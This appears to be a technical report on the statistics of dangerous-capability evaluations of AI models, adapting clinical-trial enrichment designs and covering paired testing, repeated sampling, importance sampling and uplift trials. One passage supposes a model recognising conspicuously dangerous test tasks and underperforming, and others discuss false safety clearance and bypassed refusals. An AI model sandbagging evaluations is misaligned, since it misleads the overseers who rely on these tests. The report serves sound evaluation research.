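| Marker-positive share, g | Ratio if marker-negatives get no benefit (r = 0) | Ratio if they get half the benefit (r = 0.5) |
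|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 4 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 16 | 2.6 |

If a quarter of patients are marker-positive and only they benefit, the average effect across all patients is a quarter of the effect in marker-positive patients. An unselected trial then needs 4² = 16 times as many patients as a trial that enrolls only marker-positive patients. If the other patients get half the benefit, the average effect is 62.5% of the effect in marker-positive patients, and the unselected trial needs only about 2.6 times as many.

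The effect on marker-negative patients matters even more when the marker is rare. As g approaches zero, the ratio approaches 1/r², so if marker-negative patients get half the benefit, enrichment saves at most a factor of four. In *Drug-Diagnostics Co-Development in Oncology*, Simon (2013) therefore recommends the enrichment design when there is a strong biological reason to expect no benefit in marker-negative patients, and a design that includes both groups when there isn't.

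Simon's *Use of Predictive Biomarker Classifiers in the Design of Pivotal Clinical Trials* gives an example of a drug that halves the death rate in the 25% of patients who are marker-positive. A trial of 107 marker-positive patients has 90% power. An unselected trial of 427 patients takes just as long to recruit but has only 45% power if the drug does nothing for marker-negative patients. If the drug lowers the death rate of marker-negative patients by 20%, the unselected trial has 92.5% power and enrichment has no advantage.

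Simon also multiplies the ratio by a correction, f, which is close to 1 unless the control group's response rate is very low. Trial planners can usually ignore f, but evaluators of rare hazardous successes have to include it because the success rates they measure are very low.

### From patients to tasks

The parts of a trial correspond to those of a model comparison as follows:

| Clinical trial | Model comparison |
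|---|---|
| Patient | Task |
| Biomarker | Task marker |
| Control treatment | Older model |
| New treatment | Newer model |
| Response to treatment | Hazardous success |
| Trial of unselected patients | Broad sample |
| Trial stratified by marker | Stratified test set |
| Trial of marker-positive patients only | Enriched subset |

In the running example, the marker is prognostic because the older model already succeeds more often on hazard-prone tasks than on others (15% against 0.1%), just as high-risk patients have more heart attacks whether or not they take the drug. The marker is also predictive because the newer model improves only on hazard-prone tasks, so r is zero.

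Evaluators can also reduce variability, as trials do, by removing tasks with broken software or ambiguous answers before testing begins. FDA warns that strict entry rules can leave out elderly patients and those with several illnesses, whom doctors will nevertheless treat. Removing every messy task could similarly leave a test set that is cleaner than any real attack. Once a trial has assigned patients to treatments, FDA doesn't allow it to drop those who fail to take their tablets, because patients who take tablets reliably tend to have better outcomes, even on a placebo. For the same reason, an evaluator shouldn't drop tasks that a model refused or abandoned.

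Model evaluation has an advantage over most of these trials because an evaluator can give the same task to both models. In most of the trials, a patient receives only one of the treatments, so the trial has to compare different people.

### Sample sizes for the running example

For now, assume that each model receives its own random set of tasks. If the older model's success rate is p₁ and the newer model's is p₂, the number of tasks per model is

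n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)².

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided false-alarm limit of 5%, and 0.84 to a power of 80%. The square of their sum is about 7.85. On a perfect enriched subset, the rates are 15% and 30%, so the fraction is (0.1275 + 0.21)/0.0225 = 15, and n is about 7.85 × 15, or 118. *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III* (Antoniou, Kolamunnage-Dona and Jorgensen, 2017) gives a version that calculates the variance from the average of the two rates, which raises n to 122.

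| Test set and score | Older model | Newer model | Tasks per model | Multiple of the perfect subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched subset, perfect marker | 15% | 30% | 118 | 1 |
| Enriched subset, imperfect marker | 6.8% | 13.5% | about 310 | 2.6 |
| Broad sample, hazardous successes only | 0.40% | 0.70% | about 9,500 | 81 |
| Broad sample, every correct answer | 78.7% | 79.0% | about 290,000 | 2,470 |

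The imperfect marker from the previous section has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The last row describes an ordinary benchmark that counts every correct answer, harmless or not. Both models answer 80% of the other tasks on it correctly.

In a broad sample, detecting the same gap of 0.3 percentage points takes about 30 times as many tasks when every correct answer counts as when only hazardous successes count. The difference comes from the ordinary tasks. When only hazardous successes count, both models score zero on nearly all of these tasks, so they take effort to run but add little noise. The evaluator mainly needs enough hazard-prone tasks, which make up one task in 50, and a sample of 9,500 contains about 190. When every correct answer counts, each ordinary task adds noise because the model may get it right or wrong. A sample of 290,000 contains about 5,800 hazard-prone tasks, but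 random variation on the other 284,000 obscures most of the information from the hazard-prone ones.

Simon's correction f, the variance in the broad sample divided by the variance in the enriched subset, quantifies this. With g at 2% and r at zero, the ratio before correction is 1/g², or 2,500. When every correct answer counts, f is 0.99 and the ratio stays close to 2,500. When only hazardous successes count, f is 0.032, which reduces the ratio to 81.

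That is closer to 1/g, which is 50. For rare events, the variance is almost equal to the success rate, so a sample in which only 2% of tasks can produce a success has roughly 2% of the enriched subset's variance. This cancels one of the two factors of 1/g. The saving exceeds 50 for two smaller reasons. At success rates of 15% and 30%, the variance is less than the rate, which favours the enriched subset by a factor of 1.33. Occasional hazardous successes on ordinary tasks also add noise to the broad sample, which contributes another factor of 1.22.

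An evaluator can avoid most of this noise without an enriched subset by labelling the tasks in a broad sample and comparing the models only on the hazard-prone ones. A sample of 5,900 tasks would contain the required 118 hazard-prone tasks, whichever score the evaluator uses. The FDA similarly allows a trial to enrol a wide range of patients and base its main analysis on the marker-positive ones, if that analysis is planned in advance.

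### If the newer model also improves on other tasks

These savings depend on r being zero. If the newer model's success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 0.1% to 1.6%, that 1.5-point gain would be a tenth of the gain on hazard-prone tasks, so r would be 0.1. A broad sample scored on hazardous successes would then need only about 630 tasks per model, and the saving from enrichment would fall from a factor of 81 to about five.

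The enriched subset would also miss most of the newer model's hazardous successes, because ordinary tasks are so numerous that they would produce 72% of them. The model's score on the subset would still be exactly 30%, so the evaluator couldn't tell from that score that r had changed.

### Giving both models the same tasks

Using the same tasks for both models halves the number of tasks that the evaluator has to find. It can also reduce the number of tests, because some tasks are easier than others for both models, and comparing results task by task removes that shared variation. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the required number as

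N = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ_D²/(p₂ − p₁)²,

where σ_D² is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on the same task:

σ_D² = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

The correlation ρ measures how much the two models tend to succeed on the same tasks. If ρ is zero, the perfect enriched subset still needs 118 tasks, with both models attempting the same ones. If ρ is 0.5, it needs 61. In 40 comparisons from a public ranking of language models, Kotawala found that the unpaired calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many tasks as the paired one. The reduction could be smaller for hazardous tasks if two models succeed in different ways.

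Standard formulas and software can lead evaluators to use too few tasks. In Kotawala's example, comparing two models with success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 requires 1,028 shared tasks. Three of five common formulas and tools return a figure for unpaired groups that gives only 515 when multiplied by 1 − ρ, as textbooks suggest. A test of that size would have much less power than planned.

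Counting disagreements also shows why pairing helps. If both models solve a task or both fail it, the result doesn't show which is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about videos, points out that the smallest detectable effect therefore shrinks as disagreements become rarer. It found a 3.0-point gain more informative than a 3.5-point gain on the same number of questions, because the systems compared for the smaller gain disagreed less often.

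Pairing, which means giving both models the same tasks, helps most in the worst case, the broad sample that counts every correct answer. That sample needs about 92,000 tasks instead of 290,000 if the models disagree on 10% of ordinary tasks, and about 6,300 if they agree on all of them. The 1/g² saving therefore overstates how much enrichment helps an evaluator who already pairs.

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes a related shortcut for trials of AI models that guide treatment. A trial of a new model reuses patient data from a trial of an older one wherever the two models make the same prediction. This saves money because predictions cost much less to obtain than patient outcomes. In a capability test, the evaluator has to run the new model on every task to find out where it disagrees with the older one, so the saving is usually smaller.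 Reuse could still be worthwhile when grading is the main expense, since two identical answers need grading only once.

### The cost of finding the tasks

An enriched trial must screen many people for each one it enrols. *Optimizing Trial Designs for Targeted Therapies* (Ondra, Jobjörnsson and colleagues, 2016) calculates the screening cost per enrolled patient by dividing the cost of one test by the share of patients who are marker-positive. In one scenario, screening costs $5,000 per person and each enrolled patient costs $50,000. At a prevalence of 5%, finding one eligible patient costs $100,000, twice the cost of having that patient in the trial.

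At a prevalence of 2%, an evaluator has to label about 5,900 tasks to find 118 hazard-prone ones. If labelling a task took as much work as running it, the enriched design would need about 6,000 units of work per model, compared with 9,500 for the broad sample scored on hazardous successes. The saving would fall from 81-fold to little more than a third. Labelling usually takes much less work than that, especially when software does it, and the evaluator can reuse the labels for later models as long as the marker remains valid. Experts who write hazard-prone tasks from scratch avoid the screening, but the resulting set doesn't show how common such tasks are.

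### When the trial methods carry over

Trial statisticians insist that the marker be fixed before the main trial starts. Simon argues that the trial should evaluate the drug in patients selected by the marker, and shouldn't be used to improve the marker. According to Matsui (2013), in *Genomic Biomarkers for Personalized Medicine*, researchers using a marker based on gene activity must specify the genes, the formula that combines them, the weight of each gene and the cut-off. An evaluator using a classifier to label tasks would likewise specify its version, its exact instructions and the score above which a task counts as hazard-prone. If experts apply the labels, the evaluator should fix the question they answer and the rule for resolving disagreements. Evaluators can do this easily, since nothing about model testing makes it harder than in medicine.

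The marker must also be accurate. In Antoniou and colleagues' formula for continuous outcomes, the sample size depends on ω, the share of marker-positive patients who have the targeted characteristic. If the others get no benefit, the trial needs 1/ω² times as many patients. In the running example ω is 45%, which implies nearly five times as many tasks. The actual increase, from 118 to about 310, is smaller because the variance also falls when successes are rarer. Adding tasks doesn't make up for hazard-prone tasks that the marker misses.

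Evaluators can check whether a marker is predictive more easily than doctors can. Matsui notes that doctors need a randomised trial to establish whether a treatment's effect differs between marker-positive and marker-negative patients. An evaluator can run two existing models on tasks with and without the marker and see where the later model improved. But this only confirms the marker for past improvements, and the next model may improve on other tasks.

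Prevalence matters only when the evaluator extends the result to the task population. The FDA likewise considers the share of marker-positive patients important information, because an enriched trial overstates how well the drug works in unselected patients.

Doctors can sometimes exclude marker-negative patients because they understand how a drug works. If the drug acts on a protein that a patient's tumour lacks, they have good reason to expect no effect. Evaluators rarely have a comparable explanation of why a model succeeds on some tasks and fails on others, so they usually have a weaker case for excluding marker-negative tasks. By FDA's reasoning, most evaluations should therefore include some of these tasks.

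A small number of ordinary tasks won't be enough to rule out a gain on them. An evaluator would need more than 1,000 ordinary tasks per model to detect a rise from 0.1% to 1% with 80% power. The FDA gives a similar warning about testing small numbers of marker-negative patients.

The order of the statistical tests also matters. One plan Simon describes compares the treatments in marker-positive patients first, then in marker-negative patients only if the first comparison shows a benefit. This keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, and it makes sense for a drug, because one that fails in likely responders probably won't help anyone else. But it is a poor plan for a hazard test, because if the marker is wrong, the evaluator will find no gain on marker-positive tasks and stop before testing the tasks on which the model has improved.

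In another plan, researchers first test all patients together at a stricter limit, such as 3%, and keep the remaining 2% for a test of marker-positive patients if the overall result isn't significant. An evaluator using this plan would need about 151 tasks on the perfect enriched subset instead of 118, plus the tasks for the overall comparison. That is a modest increase for a test that can also detect gains outside the marker. Researchers can also change a trial's enrolment midway, under rules they set beforehand.

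The trial formulas also assume independent results. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted code editing, tested each model on 36 tasks and repeated each comparison 13 times, producing 468 pairs of results per model. Repeats of the same task gave such similar results that, in the worst case, the 468 pairs carried about as much information as 38 independent pairs. One model's apparent improvement of 27.6 points was below 34.9 points, the smallest improvement the experiment could reliably detect for that model.

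Different tasks can be related too. Kotawala compared nine pairs of neighbouring models in a ranking based on 12,032 questions and found that four of the gaps between their scores were too small for a test of that size to detect reliably. When the calculation allowed for similarities between questions in the same subject, six were too small. Enrichment makes this problem worse if the marker selects many tasks that depend on the same few techniques or software flaws. An evaluator who has 118 tasks based on 20 flaws should plan the test's size around the number of flaws rather than the number of tasks.

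Finally, a model may respond to the features used to select test tasks, whereas a patient's tumour doesn't change when a laboratory measures it. The tasks in enriched subsets are conspicuously dangerous, which could increase refusals or evaluation awareness. If the newer model underperformed as a result and its success rate on hazard-prone tasks halved, it would score 15%, the same as the older model, and no number of additional tasks would reveal the difference between them.

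### Ruling a capability out

Researchers run a superiority trial to show that a new treatment is better than another, and a noninferiority trial to show that it isn't worse by more than a chosen margin. An AI evaluation resembles a superiority trial when it finds the newer model more hazardous, and a noninferiority trial when it clears that model.

FDA explains that in a superiority trial, a poor marker makes the trial larger or slower but doesn't lead to a false claim that the drug works. In a noninferiority trial, a poor prognostic marker can lead to a false conclusion. If the trial enrols patients at little risk, the established drug has little to prevent, so an ineffective new drug can look just as good.

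Safety arguments for AI models often depend on this kind of conclusion. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that many of them rest on the assumption that a model probably can't cause harm with a capability it hasn't shown in tests. Under that assumption, a less sensitive test makes the model more likely to be judged safe.

As the previous section showed, the imperfect marker makes the newer model's success rate look like 13.5% instead of 30%, so the model could pass a threshold of 20%. A larger test makes this false clearance more likely, because it narrows the confidence interval around 13.5% without correcting the error. If the evaluator requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below 20%, the newer model would pass nearly nine times in ten with 310 flagged tasks and almost every time with 1,000.

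The same thing can happen when the evaluator compares the newer model with an older, already released one. The true gap is 15 points on hazard-prone tasks but only 6.7 points on flagged tasks. If the evaluator had set a margin of 10 points as the largest acceptable increase, the gap on flagged tasks would seem to be within it.

The evaluator can correct the figure if a separate check has shown that 45% of flagged tasks are truly hazard-prone. The evaluator subtracts the small contribution from harmless tasks, then divides by 0.45, which brings the estimate back to 30%. This correction depends on expert labels that are more accurate than the marker.

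For noninferiority trials, the FDA recommends selecting patients by criteria similar to those of earlier trials in which the established drug worked. An evaluator could follow this advice by running a positive control, a model already known to have the capability, on the same subset as the new model. If the control scored 30% on well-checked hazard-prone tasks but only 13.5% on the subset, the evaluator would know that the subset was diluted with tasks that are not hazard-prone before relying on it to clear a model.

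Even a well-designed noninferiority trial can show only that a difference is probably smaller than the margin, not that there is no difference. The evaluator therefore has to explain why an increase as large as the margin would be acceptable.

### A marker that misled about the outcome

A marker can be accurate and still mislead if it measures something other than the outcome that matters. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known example. After a heart attack, patients with more than ten premature beats an hour had four times the usual rate of sudden death, so doctors hoped that suppressing these beats with drugs would save lives. Researchers gave encainide and flecainide to patients who had recently had heart attacks. They then randomly assigned only the patients whose premature beats had fallen by at least 70% to a drug or a placebo. These patients seemed the most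 likely to benefit, but the drugs more than doubled their death rate.

FDA says that suppressing premature beats may predict survival poorly or, more likely, that the drugs disturbed the heart's rhythm in some other way. The agency stresses that the enrichment design worked. The trial selected patients by their heartbeats but counted deaths, so it could show that the hoped-for benefit didn't exist. If it had counted premature beats as the outcome, the drugs would have appeared to work.

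In the follow-up trial, CAST II, the researchers also compared the drug with a placebo during the selection period. Nineteen patients died on the drug and one on the placebo, and the trial stopped early. Without that comparison, the deaths would have been hard to interpret, because some patients die soon after a heart attack anyway. An evaluator who tries out candidate tasks on the tested model should likewise keep and report the results, including any hazardous successes on tasks left out of the final set.

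AI evaluations often use scores that, like premature heartbeats, are only indirectly related to harm, such as scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a training method that lowered models' WMDP scores while largely preserving their general abilities, but cautions that a lower score doesn't show that the hazardous capability is gone. An evaluator could use WMDP-style questions as a marker to find subjects that need closer testing. To find out whether the method had reduced the danger, the evaluator would have to give the model the harmful steps, or safe stand-ins for them, and count how many it completed.

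## Rare successes on a single task: repeated attempts and reweighted sampling

Enrichment helps an evaluator find tasks on which a model is more likely to succeed. It doesn't help when the evaluator already has the right task but the model succeeds on it only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. The evaluator must then repeat the task many times or estimate the success rate indirectly.

### The chance of at least one success

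If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts and a 95% chance in 300. OpenAI's simulated network attacks count a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model with a 5% chance per attempt would pass 56% of the time. A model that failed all 16 attempts could still have a success rate as high as 17%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

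This probability is the right measure when an attacker can retry easily, recognise a success and avoid being stopped. Software exploits often meet the first two conditions, because a program can check whether an exploit works. The success rate per attempt is the better measure when checking is slow, as with a laboratory protocol that may take weeks to test. An attacker who has 100 such protocols, only one of them sound, still has to find the sound one.

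Monitoring also limits retries. Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or about 17%, even if the attacker would otherwise keep trying indefinitely.

Putting an estimated success rate into the formula tends to underestimate the chance of at least one success. If a model succeeds twice in 200 attempts, the formula gives 63% for 100 attempts. An unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of 100 of those 200 attempts that contain at least one success, which is 75%.

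An average success rate across tasks isn't enough for this calculation either. With ten attempts at each task, a model that averages 30% could solve anywhere from 30% to about 97% of them at least once, depending on how its successes are spread across the tasks.

### More tasks or more attempts

Suppose an evaluator runs k attempts at each of m randomly chosen tasks. The variance of the average success rate is

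σ_B²/m + σ_W²/(mk),

where σ_B² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and σ_W² is the average of p(1 − p) within tasks. Extra attempts reduce only the second term, while extra tasks reduce both.

In an earlier example, the older model had a 55% chance of success on a fifth of the hazard-prone tasks and a 5% chance on the others. This makes σ_B² 0.04 and σ_W² 0.0875. An evaluator could divide 1,000 attempts as follows:

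| Tasks | Attempts per task | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 100 | 6.4 points |

Spreading a fixed number of attempts over more tasks never makes the estimate less precise or lowers the chance of finding at least one success. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of succeeding per attempt on 2% of tasks and no chance on the others. One attempt at each of 1,000 tasks would miss the capability 0.2% of the time, while ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would miss it 14% of the time.

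Repeated attempts become worthwhile when new tasks are expensive. The most efficient number of attempts per task is

k = √[(σ_W²/σ_B²) × (cost of a task/cost of an attempt)].

If writing and checking a task costs as much as 50 attempts, k is about 10 in this example. A budget equal to 6,000 attempts would then pay for 100 tasks with ten attempts each, giving a standard error of 2.2 points. The same budget would pay for 117 tasks with one attempt each, giving a standard error of 3.3 points, or 40 tasks with 100 attempts each, giving a standard error of 3.2 points.

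The evaluator needs at least two attempts at some tasks to estimate the two variances separately. Determining whether the model can ever complete one particular dangerous step may require many more attempts.

### What 10,000 attempts revealed

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, measured how much testing a single answer per request can miss. The researchers gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no wording designed to defeat the safety training. For each request, they generated one answer by always choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), then sampled 10,000 answers at random. A grading model decided which answers were harmful.

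| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with any harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repetition also makes grading errors matter more. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never produced one. The Olmo result suggests a lower error rate, since 82% of its requests had no flagged answers. If the error rate were the same for every model, it could be no more than about 1 in 50,000, which would account for at most 18 of Llama 3.1 8B's 74 percentage points. But the grader may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others', so a person should read a sample of the flagged answers.

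Small changes in wording can matter as much as repetition. Angell and colleagues estimated harm rates for 25 ordinary rewordings of nearly every request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated rate rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the most harmful rewording. An evaluator who repeats one wording thousands of times may therefore measure the harm rate for that wording precisely and still learn little about the rates for other wordings.

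### Importance sampling, step by step

Direct repetition becomes impractical when the event is rare. Estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 30% takes about 110,000 attempts. Importance sampling can reduce this number by using a variant of the model, modified so that it produces the event more often.

The evaluator draws k outputs from the variant and grades each one, recording h = 1 if the event occurs and h = 0 if it doesn't. For each output x that contains the event, the evaluator calculates the probability of that exact output under the original model, p(x), and under the variant, q(x). The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the output's weight. The estimated rate for the original model is

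(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

An output that the variant produces 500 times as often as the original does therefore counts as 1/500 of an event. The estimate is correct on average as long as the variant can produce every event-containing output that the original can.

Suppose the original model can reach a harmful result by a main route or a side route, with a total probability of 0.1%. The table compares two variants of the model that each reach that result half the time.

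| Route | Original model | Well-matched variant | Weight | Poorly matched variant | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.08% | 40% | 0.002 | 0.001% | 80 |
| Side | 0.02% | 10% | 0.002 | 50% | 0.0004 |

With 1,000 outputs from the well-matched variant, the evaluator would see about 500 events, each with a weight of 0.002, and estimate a rate of 0.1% with a relative error of about 3%. Direct sampling would need about a million outputs for the same relative error.

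The poorly matched variant almost never takes the main route. In 99% of evaluations with 1,000 outputs, the evaluator would see only the side route and estimate a rate of about 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate. In the other 1%, a single output by the main route would push the estimate to about 8%, 80 times the true rate. These errors balance out over many evaluations, but the estimate from any single evaluation would be far from the true rate.

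Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, divide the variance into two corresponding parts:

(μ²/k) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here μ is the original model's event rate and r is the variant's. The quantity χ² measures how differently the two models distribute their events among the possible routes. It is zero for the well-matched variant and about 32,000 for the poorly matched one. Although the poorly matched variant produces the event half the time, using it would require about 64 times as many outputs as direct sampling.

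Effective sample size, the usual diagnostic, can miss this problem. It is (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w, and it falls when a few weights dominate. If the evaluator sees only the side route, all the event weights are equal and the effective sample size looks ideal. Yang and colleagues warn that a finite sample can't rule out large weights on routes it doesn't contain.

Long outputs make matching harder because each weight is a product of ratios, one per token. If the two models differ by 1% in the same direction at every token, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, and a hacking attempt can be many thousands of tokens long.

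### How well importance sampling has worked

Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per request from their variants and got estimates that generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and overall it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. It could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The check is weakest for the rarest events. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 direct samples contain about one success, so the reference figure has a relative error of about 100%. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers.

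Yang and colleagues tested reweighted sampling on events whose rates they could calculate accurately, such as the appearance of a particular word in text from two small models. For 60 events with rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, 95% of estimates from 128 samples typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. At rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, the method used less than 1/800 of the computation of direct sampling on the smaller model, including the computation for building the variants.

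The method saved much less computation for events that required three particular words. When the words had to appear in a fixed order, it took more than twice as much computation as direct sampling for events with a rate of 1 in 10,000. It took about 30% less at 1 in 33,000 and was 35 times as efficient at 1 in 800,000. Direct sampling is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who needs a new variant for every task, unless the event is very rare.

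### Splitting promising attempts

Weighted ensemble sampling uses only the original model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many outputs, pause them at intervals and group the partial outputs by how likely they seem to lead to the event. They then copy outputs in promising groups and drop some of the others, while keeping each group's total weight the same. If one output with a weight of 1/100 becomes ten copies, each copy has a weight of 1/1,000. The estimated probability of the event is the total weight of the final outputs that contain it.

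This estimate is correct on average for any grouping, but it is precise only if the grouping predicts success. Liu and colleagues tested a small story-writing model that wrote a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. When they grouped outputs at random, 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero. Grouping by the toxicity of the text so far was less efficient than direct sampling. The best grouping used the model's internal state early on and toxicity later. It halved the number of samples needed, but the standard deviation across runs was still larger than the rate itself.

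With Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 samples per run, the method's average estimates were closer to the reference rates than those from importance sampling in all three reported categories of harmful request. But direct sampling would have been at least as precise in two of them, where the rates were 2.6% and 3.8%. In the third, where the rate was 0.25%, the spread between runs suggests that direct sampling would have needed roughly five times as many samples to match the method's precision, though five runs are too few to estimate that spread well.

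An evaluator who later broadens the definition of harm can reuse the samples. In one test with a broader definition, the best weighted ensemble estimates were within about 2% of the reference rate. The importance sampling estimate was 58% too low because its variant targeted the original, narrower event.

Activation-space splitting also works in stages, expressing a rare probability as a product of larger ones. For example, six stages that each have a 10% chance give a probability of 1 in a million. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to activations, the internal numbers a model uses to calculate its next token. At each stage, their method keeps the activations closest to producing a chosen token and makes new variations of them.

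The variations come from a statistical distribution fitted to real activations. If that distribution is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, and some simulated activations may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu traced several severe underestimates to a poor fit. They tested only models with one to four layers, and each event was a single next token after random input, so the results are weak evidence about long answers from modern models.

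### Extrapolating from larger rates

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small sample of requests to predict the worst case among many more. They estimate the harm rate p for each request in the sample and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotting each against log n, where one request in n scores at least that high. Extending the line gives the highest score, and so the highest harm rate, to expect among a larger number of requests.

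In tests with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true highest rate 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each request gets one answer:

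1 − Π(1 − pᵢ).

The probability that at least one request succeeds can be high even if each request is unlikely to succeed. With 100,000 independent requests, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, it is about 63%.

The forecasts assume that future requests resemble the sample, but attackers change their requests when they fail. The forecasts also depend heavily on the ten highest rates, which might be different in another sample. Most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller test, sampled answers were checked for a keyword, but finding the keyword doesn't show that the instructions in an answer would work.

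In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri use logit path extrapolation, which extrapolates across versions of a model instead of across requests. They blend the original model with a less safe variant in varying proportions, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extend the line to the original model.

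They tested it on one model, Qwen 3 4B, using requests that had produced no compliance in 100 attempts. The method distinguished requests that would produce compliance within 100,000 attempts from those that wouldn't, and did this as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer attempts. It also beat importance sampling. But this test shows only that the method ranks requests well, because the ranking would be the same even if all its estimated rates were ten times too low. If the true relationship curves near the original model, the estimates will be wrong, and more sampling won't fix them.

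| Method | Main assumption | How it goes wrong | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The variant covers the original model's main routes to the event | Usually too low, occasionally far too high | Harmful requests, flattery, invented facts, chosen words, profanity |
| Weighted ensemble | Partial outputs show which attempts are promising | Zeros or widely scattered estimates | Toxic stories, harmful requests |
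| Activation-space splitting | The fitted distribution matches real activations | Too high or too low, depending on the mismatch | Single tokens in very small models |
| Extrapolation between requests | Future requests resemble the sample and the trend continues | Depends on the ten highest rates | Dangerous substances, multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions |
| Logit path extrapolation | The logarithm of the rate follows a straight line | A curved trend biases the estimate | Harmful requests |

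### Refusal and lack of skill

A low success rate can mean that a model usually refuses or that it usually fails. If R is the refusal rate and s is the success rate when the model tries, then

p = (1 − R)s.

A model that refuses 98% of the time and succeeds in half of its remaining attempts has an overall success rate of 1%. A model that never refuses but succeeds only once in 100 attempts has the same rate. An attacker who bypasses the first model's refusals will succeed half the time, but the second model has no refusals to bypass. The evaluator should therefore record refusals and failed attempts separately.

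None of the five methods has been shown to work for rare successes that depend on skill. The tests with harmful requests mainly measured how often a model complied. The other tests involved flattery, invented facts, toxic or profane text, particular words, or choices between two actions. The rise from 1.6% to 74%, for example, is evidence about how reliably Llama 3.1 8B refuses, but it doesn't show that the model can carry out a difficult attack.

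Importance sampling is especially hard to use when success depends on skill. Sampling from a variant that refuses less can make compliance common, but the variant won't solve a problem that the model doesn't know how to solve. If an evaluator modified the model so that it often succeeded, that would be important evidence about what an attacker with access to the model's weights could achieve. The evaluator could instead sample from a stronger model, but the coverage problem would recur if the weaker model would almost never write the stronger model's solutions.

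Weighted ensemble sampling may be easier to adapt because it doesn't need a variant. In a hacking task, the evaluator could save the state of the model and the simulated network each time the model gained access to another machine, then run several continuations from that point. This would help only if reaching such a milestone made final success more likely.

For now, the most dependable way to measure a rare success that depends on skill is to repeat the task directly and check the results automatically. If the task has clear stages, the evaluator can also measure each one separately. Suppose an attack has five steps and the model has a 25% chance of completing each one after completing those before it. It would complete the whole attack in about 0.1% of attempts, so 500 full attempts would probably produce no successes. With 100 attempts at each step, the evaluator could estimate the overall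 rate with a relative error of about 39%.

The calculation is valid only if each test starts from the kind of position the model would reach by itself, because starting from an expert's tidy solution to the previous step could make the next one easier. The stage results also matter separately from the calculation, because an attacker who can check and retry each step would need about 20 attempts on average to complete the attack, instead of about 1,000.

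## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

An uplift trial compares how well people do the same tasks with and without access to a model, whereas the methods described so far test a model by itself. Researchers assign access at random because people who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or more motivated than those who don't. Because uplift trials study people, the methods of clinical trials apply more directly to them than to other kinds of model evaluation.

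### Setting up the comparison

The control group should have the resources that an attacker would have without the model, usually the internet with AI tools blocked. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, also recommend running the model alone on the same tasks. If it does as well alone as people do with it, the participants may only be passing on its answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, often found that models did better alone than novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance.

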